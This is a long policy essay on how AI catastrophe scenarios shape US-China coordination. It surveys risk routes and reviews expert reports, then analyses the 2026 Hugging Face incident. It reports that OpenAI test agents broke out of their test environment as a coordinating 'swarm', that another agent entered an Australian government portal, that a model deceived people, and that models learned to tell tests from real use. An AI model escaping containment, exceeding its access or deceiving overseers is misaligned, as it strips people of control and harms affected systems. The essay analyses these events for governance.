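| Biological misuse: someone uses AI to make a pathogen | Potentially everyone, including the attacker's own country | AI developers and sellers of synthetic DNA | Access to models that help people make pathogens | Partly: tests can measure a model's help to novices, but nobody knows how much is too much |
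| Cyberattack on power, hospitals or banks | Mainly the target country | Governments' own hackers, and AI developers | Attacks on certain targets, and access to the most capable models | For targets, yes; for capability, no |
| Nuclear escalation: AI misleads or hurries leaders in a crisis | The countries at war, and others through famine | Nuclear-armed governments | AI's part in decisions to launch | Yes, as a rule that only humans may order a launch |
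| Sudden loss of control | Everyone | The few companies that build the most capable systems | Training above a set size, or AI that improves itself | Only a chosen one, since nobody knows the danger point |
| Accumulative risk | Most people, unevenly | Developers and the many organisations that use AI | Many separate uses, from surveillance to automated trading | No |
| Concentration of power: a company or government uses AI to dominate the rest | Everyone except the winner | The leading company or government | Control of the most capable systems | No |

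Concentration of power is the least suitable basis for an agreed catastrophe scenario because it would divide countries. Whoever seizes power benefits from it, so a government that expects to win the AI race has little reason to fear this outcome, while its rivals have strong reason to.

Nuclear escalation is the route with the clearest rule. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Like Schelling's "no gas", a ban on machines ordering a nuclear launch is easy to state, and governments can adopt it without knowing how much automation would start a war. They would also give up little, because few leaders want to leave that decision to a machine.

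A sudden loss of control over AI would harm everyone, and only a few companies would have to hold back to prevent it. But they would have to give up the most valuable part of their work, and nobody can tell them how far they can safely go.

### What researchers have established

The evidence is much stronger for some routes than for others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published before December 2025 for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Cyberattacks have the most real-world evidence because criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such tools.

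The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop them. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and it remains hard to judge how much of an obstacle these are.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. This part of the assessment has dated quickly. By November 2026, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, could cite frontier models that had crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems.

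In a 2025 report, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how AI could kill every human being through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. They could not describe a scenario in which extinction was certain, but they could not rule extinction out. They thought that to cause it, an AI system would need extinction as a goal, control over the physical systems that could bring it about, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to deceive people or persuade them to help.

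According to ABC News, RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have safeguards. This could change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI system broke into those systems. Another RAND study found that several ways AI might contribute to a major war were unlikely to trigger one directly, partly because leaders usually try to contain crises.

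Pathogens threaten human survival more than nuclear war does, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, which summarises the views of Michael Vermeer, one of the extinction report's researchers. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. In RAND's biological scenario, humans oversee and carry out the attack, so it involves people misusing AI more than AI turning against them.

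A war or plague that killed a billion people would fall far short of extinction but would still be an excellent reason for a treaty. People who fear superintelligence would also object that RAND could only assess methods that humans have thought of. Both points are fair, but the second makes governments harder to persuade, because they would have to fear something that nobody can describe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

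Most well-known AI catastrophe scenarios are sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the alternative, "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

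Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices have given hackers millions of ways in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, causing a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, riots spread, and people cannot agree on what has happened because they no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and they drift into war.

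Under the decisive hypothesis, one AI system causes the damage and affects everything at once. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many systems each damage one part of society, which makes the other parts more fragile.

Decisive and accumulative risks also call for different institutions. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Only the first proposal looks much like a treaty that sets a limit.

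Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict by arguing that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies really work. This is a good reply for researchers, who can use it to decide what to monitor, but it is less helpful to negotiators, who need to know which activity to limit and by how much. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of risk to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. However, climate negotiators can add up emissions in a common unit, and there is no such unit for harms as different as fake videos and lost jobs.

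Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to make such dangers more concrete by breaking each into steps. Each pathway model starts with a hazard, or potential source of harm, followed by an event that releases it and the consequences. In the biological model, for example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and spread one. Governments could intervene early by limiting what the tool can do, or later by preparing for a pandemic.

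The best point to intervene depends on the scenario. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts nearly all the safeguards before the dangerous system exists, since there may be no chance to act afterwards. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that does many jobs well. Most people want such AI, so Chin concentrates on what happens after it is built, such as how society adopts it and whether people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.

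Chin also offers an explanation for the vagueness that Coxon admitted to. People who warn of a sudden takeover usually argue that building a superintelligence would lead to disaster by default, whatever method it used to cause it. They have little reason to work out the physical details, because their remedy is to avoid building it. That reasoning is logically sound, but it doesn't show the public how the disaster would happen.

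### Four candidates for a canonical scenario

Four candidates show how hard it is to combine the five marks of a canonical scenario.

| Candidate | Name | Image | Mechanism | Harm to all | Acceptance by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper clip factories | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Partly | Yes | In one ending | No |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
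| AI-assisted pandemic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the paper clip story in 2003. In it, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips kills people so that they can't switch it off, and turns everything it can reach, including their bodies, into paper clips. The story explains why a harmless goal could be dangerous, since almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. But nobody expects this to happen, and the absurdity that makes the story memorable also makes it easy to dismiss. It also doesn't show when a government could step in.

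A group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this much more detailed scenario, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and the two countries race. In one ending, the AI systems deceive their makers and kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the United States slows down long enough to regain control and comes out ahead of China. A Chinese official would see China portrayed as a thief and, in the second ending, as the loser. An American official could conclude that the United States should race more carefully rather than seek a treaty.

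In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so a country could not save itself by building it first. They include a story about an AI system that escapes from its company and spreads an engineered disease, but present it as only one possibility. They think the outcome can be predicted without knowing how it would happen, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. They propose that an international authority monitor any collection of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. They set the number low as a precaution, since nobody knows how many chips would be dangerous. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted the argument behind this proposal.

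An AI-assisted pandemic has no familiar name, but it comes closest to meeting the other criteria. People can picture it because of COVID-19. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a security institute in Geneva, "almost no government dissents" from the concern about biological and chemical weapons. It also reports that in May 2026 Bessent announced plans for a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

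Even in the pandemic scenario, it is hard to say what to forbid. ABC News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research on making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, but acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines. Guarding against a pandemic also requires less of governments than guarding against the other scenarios. Two countries that both fear terrorists can restrict access to their models and screen DNA orders while still racing each other to develop AI. Agreeing on the scenario that rivals are most likely to accept would therefore do little to make them restrain frontier AI. This fits the historical pattern of agreements that require little of their members.

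### How variety could weaken political will

If no single scenario is going to win general agreement, the variety may do harm by dividing officials' attention. Qiao and colleagues, who led a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, assume that governance resources and public attention are limited. They consider crime, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing concerns. They also want governments to assess catastrophic risks in advance, but note that the conditions that could trigger them are poorly understood.

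Everyday harms create more work for officials. Media reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, according to an OECD database that Qiao and colleagues cite, and passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. The increase may partly reflect heavier news coverage. But officials dealing with voice-cloning fraud this week will tend to put off work on a danger that has never happened. Agreeing on a single catastrophe scenario would not help much, because the competition for their attention comes mainly from fraud and deepfakes, which would continue whichever scenario governments chose.

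Disputes among people who warn about AI could do more damage than the lack of one agreed scenario, because a minister who wants to do nothing can quote either side against the other. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on bias and other social harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh describes a wider split between people who study ethical harms and people who study extinction.

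Some of the dispute is about whether there is a danger at all. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and helped AI companies recruit. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". Agreeing on one scenario might reconcile Hinton's supporters with Gebru's, but it would not persuade someone who thinks companies promote such scenarios for their own benefit. No one has shown that these disputes changed a government's position.

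The variety also spreads negotiations across forums that each deal with a different part of the problem, such as the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, AI summits, and meetings between the United States and China. Expert reports divide the subject too. Qiao and colleagues leave out military AI, while Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition, partly to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel. Kasirzadeh warns that such divisions create blind spots where risks can build up. For instance, a body that oversees banks and a body that oversees power grids might each miss that both rely on the same AI model.

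But splitting up a subject can also make agreement easier. Governments banned nuclear tests, biological weapons and medium-range missiles in separate treaties, and would probably have waited much longer for a single treaty on weapons of mass destruction. Separate forums are a serious problem for accumulative risk, where the danger comes from connections between sectors, but less of a problem for biological misuse or nuclear command, which a specialised agreement could address.

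### What Washington and Beijing fear

Differences in what governments fear are the most plausible obstacle to coordination, and there is some direct evidence for this. In May 2024, the United States and China held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted from AI risks to trade.

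Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser during the talks, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials were much less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match general human abilities. They therefore found talk of losing control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how China was using AI. This is what we would expect if the claim were true, although Sullivan had an interest in blaming the other side for disappointing talks.

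Chinese experts were moving closer to the American view soon afterwards. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body published a new framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of openly available models. An expert quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* says many people on both sides shared similar concerns during years of unofficial meetings on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

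By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments had almost swapped positions. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen that November, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

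The Chinese and American governments' stated fears nevertheless overlap a good deal. In its account of the September talks, China proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The American side wanted to keep advanced models from terrorists, and planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Both governments want to prevent misuse, at least when a third party is responsible. Cyberattacks are a more awkward subject because each government suspects the other of carrying them out.

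"Human control" is also vague enough to hide disagreement. It could mean that a general approves each strike, that engineers can switch off a superintelligence, or that the state supervises what chatbots tell its citizens. With a shared scenario, leaders might notice that they disagree before they try to write rules.

The clearest divide between China and the United States is over what each fears from the other. In July 2026 Xi called for human control of AI while warning against "overstretching the national security concept", according to a column in Jewish World Review. The column adds that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. China-US Focus similarly describes a suspicion in China that American talk of security is a way to hold the country back, even though both sides see a danger in losing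 control of AI. A more convincing catastrophe scenario would not remove that suspicion, and one from Washington might strengthen it.

This evidence supports only a modest version of the claim. Different fears probably hampered the 2024 talks. China's public statements then moved towards the American concern about loss of control, but no binding limits followed. Leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they privately believe. China lags behind in advanced chips and would gain from rules that slowed the leading country, so Xi had reasons to call for safety cooperation whatever he thought of the danger.

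### One measure against several dangers

The best reply to the claim that coordination requires one agreed scenario is that the same measure can help prevent several disasters. Suppose the United States expects to lose 8 units of value from AI-assisted pandemics and nothing from loss of control over AI, while China expects the reverse. If a safety test for new models halves both dangers, each country expects to save 4 units. If the test costs each country 3 units, both expect to be better off with it, even though they disagree about which danger justifies it.

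American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top AI models, and the two countries have the most powerful clusters of AI chips, according to Brookings' *U.S. and China*. Four of Chin's six models of catastrophe, those for biological weapons, cyberattacks and both kinds of loss of control, begin with a capable AI system. A fifth, on environmental damage, begins with the data centers that run such systems. Tests before release, limits on the largest training runs and better protection against theft could therefore reduce several dangers at once.

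GCSP argues that governments are already moving in this direction. The article lists four shared concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also describes rules or proposals in South Korea, China and the United States that would single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations or more. Governments could agree on a measurable threshold like this without knowing where the real danger begins. GCSP also suggests that developers report serious incidents within about 72 hours, whatever the cause.

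This reading is optimistic. The article calls these the risks that "nobody disputes" but then describes the fourth as the most debated. Countries that adopt similar rules for their own reasons are in what Keohane calls harmony, which may not be cooperation at all. Practical work has also lagged. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Incident reporting would help against almost every route to disaster, so disagreement about scenarios is a poor explanation for its absence.

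Another advantage of a varied list is that the dangers add up. Suppose a government thinks there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is about 27%, because the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A government that would ignore any one of these dangers might take the total seriously. Research on "unpacking" a risk into specific scenarios suggests that the public may respond to a list in a similar way.

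Lists can also bring together people who would not join the same campaign. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative hypothesis could reconcile people who worry about surveillance or lost jobs with those who worry about extinction, since it treats surveillance and job losses as possible causes of extinction. International proposals for red lines already cover several dangers, such as AI that copies itself without permission, deceives people, carries out cyberattacks or helps make weapons. The 1963 test ban similarly appealed to both parents who feared fallout and leaders who had just come close to nuclear war.

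The reply works best for biological misuse, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, where the danger begins with a few very capable models. Even in these cases, governments may have only a short time to act. Bengio and colleagues point out that once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they cannot recall the model and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Better algorithms also let developers achieve the same results with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering any limit based on computing power.

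A limit on training would do little to prevent nuclear escalation, because a fairly ordinary AI system could mislead a general. It would also leave much accumulative risk in place, since that risk depends on how thousands of organisations use existing models. It could even worsen concentration of power. If governments allow only a few licensed companies to train the most capable systems, those companies and the states that supervise them gain the advantage that other people fear. People worried about tyranny might therefore oppose a treaty limiting training that people worried about extinction might accept.

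## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most warnings that AI could escape human control were forecasts. That summer, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their own systems had done things nobody wanted, and one of these gave the public a new way to picture the danger. If the lack of a clear and believable threat had been holding governments back, these disclosures should have brought them closer to an agreement. The United States and China did announce regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, but their leaders had agreed to talk about AI two months before the most famous incident became public.

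| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 14 September | Trump calls talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" |
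| 25–26 September | Washington and Beijing announce the dialogue and incident channel |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the Accord |

OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. A week later, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described the incident as the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long worried about. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI used the same phrase on 26 August.

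ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions two other incidents: an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, and an Anthropic model deceived real people. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, argues that steady headlines about such incidents in August and early September increased public anxiety.

### How the swarm became famous

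On 26 August, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published reports that made the Hugging Face incident much easier to picture. The first accounts had described AI models breaking into a company, and the new reports added that about 1,200 agents had worked together and that some had called the group a "swarm" and a "collective". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that the agents had chosen a leader and had "kamikaze" members. Lieu and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would require the biggest AI companies to be able to disable their systems quickly.

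By 23 September, CBS News was covering AI swarms in its business pages. *What is an "AI swarm"* put them at the centre of the warnings about AI's danger to humanity and compared the agents to hordes of digital extras from *The Matrix*. The comparison probably made the agents easier to picture, but it could also make them look like fantasy, as the Terminator had done for autonomous weapons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. Amodei accepted that the incident had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, but thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars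 of damage, which puts the danger between March and September 2027. That is unusually precise for a warning about AI, but it is still hard to test. Amodei was predicting what a swarm could do, and a year without such an attack would not prove that it couldn't.

Amodei wanted to slow development without halting it, and his essay proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

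Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support within days. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to form a cartel and suggested that they feared lawsuits if their models enabled a large cyberattack. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned to principles for legislation, which governments can adopt without waiting for a foreign rival.

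### Whether the swarm is a canonical scenario

Both a minister and a newspaper reader would recognise the swarm by name. But people can imagine a thousand programs plotting together more easily than they can imagine what would happen to their own town afterwards. With the ozone hole, the risk of skin cancer connected the danger to people's own lives.

Amodei describes part of a mechanism. Agents escape a test and gain control of the internet, but after that he predicts only that the damage would grow as AI became more powerful. Governments could interrupt this sequence by securing test environments, restricting what agents can reach or slowing the training of more capable models, and the scenario gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others. It does meet the requirement of harm to all parties, because losing the internet would hurt the country whose company had built the agents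 as much as anyone.

According to ChinaTechNews, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to give the United States one. Amodei had made the Chinese accusation easier to believe by promising that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. The tone softened before the September summit, but Xi warned there about misuse by people with bad intentions, whereas the swarm was frightening because no such person was involved.

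People alarmed by the incident did not settle on the swarm as the disaster to prevent either, although it became well-known evidence that AI is dangerous. Ferguson treated what the models had done as a reason to expect an AI-enabled terrorist attack, financial crisis, pandemic or even world war. Klare used the incident to introduce a map of several pathways to extinction.

### The dispute over what the incident showed

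OpenAI had said its agents were responsible, but people disagreed about why they did it. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents had not gone rogue, but had followed a logical path to an outside server after OpenAI failed to restrict them properly. Higgins thinks commentators who wrote about AI "civilizations" were repeating the industry's advertising, because companies benefit when people believe their agents are immensely powerful.

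Others also blamed OpenAI more than its models. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, pointed out that humans had designed the experiment and kept it running after the warning signs appeared. Sabin (2026) supports part of this in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reporting that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. By contrast, OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue but later concluded that misalignment had driven it, meaning the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want.

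Higgins is right about the civilizations but overstates the main point. Higgins writes that the agents coordinated on OpenAI's instructions, but according to Muncaster, METR found that OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Poor security and misaligned models can also both explain the incident, since a secure enough test would have contained these agents and better-behaved agents would not have tried to get out. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, adds that a system can deceive people without malice or any wish to rebel, because deception helps it get a good score. A reader can therefore take the incident seriously without accepting the talk of rebellious machines.

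The remedy depends on the cause. If OpenAI was careless, better security and outside audits might be enough, and each country could require them at home. If the problem lies in how companies train their most capable models, other developers, including Chinese ones, are likely to face it too, which strengthens the case for joint limits. Amodei took the second view and cited similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

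Chernobyl suggests that governments can agree on some measures before they agree on what caused a disaster. In August 1986 Soviet officials blamed the disaster mainly on the reactor's operators, and it took until 1992 for the IAEA's safety advisers to put much more weight on the reactor's design. Yet the two conventions on notification and emergency help were ready by September 1986, because governments only had to know where the radiation had come from, not why the reactor had exploded. By the same logic, the argument between Higgins and OpenAI need not hold up an agreement to report AI incidents, but it is a much bigger obstacle to an agreement that limits how companies train their models.

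Outsiders also had less evidence than they had after Chernobyl in 1986, when Swedish workers detected the radiation with their own instruments. METR relied on OpenAI for access, and Higgins notes that METR's report did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach or the quality of the company's own investigation. Csernatoni says that institutions can investigate such incidents only as far as the laboratories choose to share their data. A Chinese official who suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, or of playing it down, would have had no independent way to check.

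Meanwhile, companies were using the incident in an older argument over whether to ban AI models that anyone can download. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance within a week to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of the same companies had just urged the US government not to ban such models. Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson, that freely available models would soon be as capable as the ones that had broken out, with safeguards that users could remove. Hawks and doves had similarly drawn opposite lessons from nuclear winter to support their existing positions.

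### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last evening, the White House announced the AI agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing published its version the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

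| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

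The texts are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government went on writing "AI". Both texts leave out most of what officials would need to know in an emergency:

- Triggers. Neither government defined an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but that phrase needs a definition too.
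- Operators. Neither text names an office or official on either side who would send a message or answer one.
- Response times. There is no deadline for reporting an incident, replying to a report or supplying further information.
- Limits on development. The two governments promised to exchange views, so neither has to test, slow down or stop anything.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is generous, because even the short 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route between Washington and Moscow and the equipment at each end, and committed each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. American and Chinese officials may have worked out such details in private or left them for later meetings.

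The channel might not have carried any message about Hugging Face. An American company's agents had broken into a platform run by a company based in New York, so Washington had no obvious duty to tell Beijing. Washington also could not have sent a prompt warning, because OpenAI's own employees did not know what was happening for several days, according to Perrigo. How quickly governments can warn each other depends on how quickly companies notice and report problems. The Australian incident was a more natural case for an alert, since an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system, but Australia is not part of this arrangement.

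The two governments also disagreed about whether their talks should lead to global rules, and the incidents had not changed either side's position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Three days after the summit, a Chinese spokesman called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

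The talks in Shenzhen in November did not resolve this. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and he still rejected global rules. The agreement that Bessent announced on military decisions was more specific, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. It also resembled President Biden and Xi's affirmation in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement about military decisions would not cover agents that escape from a company's tests.

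### The White House Accord

Four days after announcing the agreement with China, Trump signed an accord with six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent, that the companies agreed to protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

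None of this is legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centers.

The Accord became more specific on 3 December. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies keep their commitments, which the agreement with China does not. But the Accord is domestic and includes no Chinese developer, so it isn't international coordination.

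### Whether the incident caused the diplomacy

The incident cannot have started the US–China dialogue, because the two leaders had agreed to hold one before OpenAI disclosed it. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes AI safety as one of the subjects that already loomed over that visit. The two countries had also held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

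The incident channel is a better candidate for a response to the incidents. The May announcement did not mention one, and the channel appeared nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which had drawn wide attention to the same subject. Public alarm grew during those weeks. Coxon's resignation attracted a great deal of attention, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Trump to seek a ban on superintelligence with Xi, and protesters in London demanded a pause. ChinaTechNews argues that existential fears forced the leading powers to respond.

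This argument relies on the order of events, though, and the channel could plausibly have another origin. Rivals often set up such links when trying to improve relations, and the same Chinese text promised an agreement on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces. Neither government mentioned Hugging Face in the passages on AI. Notes from the September talks showing that Bessent cited the incident as the reason for an alert system would be close to conclusive evidence, but nobody has published any.

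Trump's statements suggest that the incident did not persuade him that AI is dangerous. Klare reports that on 14 September Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" and likened the people behind it to those who warn about climate change. His administration announced the channel eleven days later. Trump may have wanted to reassure worried voters before the midterm elections without sharing their worry, which would mean that a warning shot can affect policy through public pressure even when it fails to convince the leader. Or Bessent, who concentrated on the channel in the talks before the summit, may have taken the danger more seriously than Trump did. Either explanation fits a measure that required almost nothing of the United States.

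AI was also only a small part of a broad negotiation. The American and Chinese teams had discussed it on 20 September during economic and trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). AI came seventh in China's list of eight results from the summit, though the order proves little about its importance. Other results included cooperation against drug trafficking, tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta, and the White House added Chinese purchases of American coal. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs". Governments that want to show that relations are improving need something to announce, and a dialogue on AI is easy to announce. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue as integral to the wider relationship,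 so a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could end it however frightening AI becomes.

The Hugging Face incident probably shaped the White House Accord, which includes a promise to prevent unintended access to systems. Companies and officials had spent two months answering questions about the incident, so one would expect them to make such a promise. The incident may also have hastened the channel, but the case for that is weaker.

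2026 may not have been a proper test of the strong claim, since the rivals never accepted the swarm as a common danger. But that does not explain why they refused to accept it. Trump and the Chinese leadership had the same public reports about the incident, and each objected that the warnings would help the other country. More detail about the swarm would not have answered that objection.

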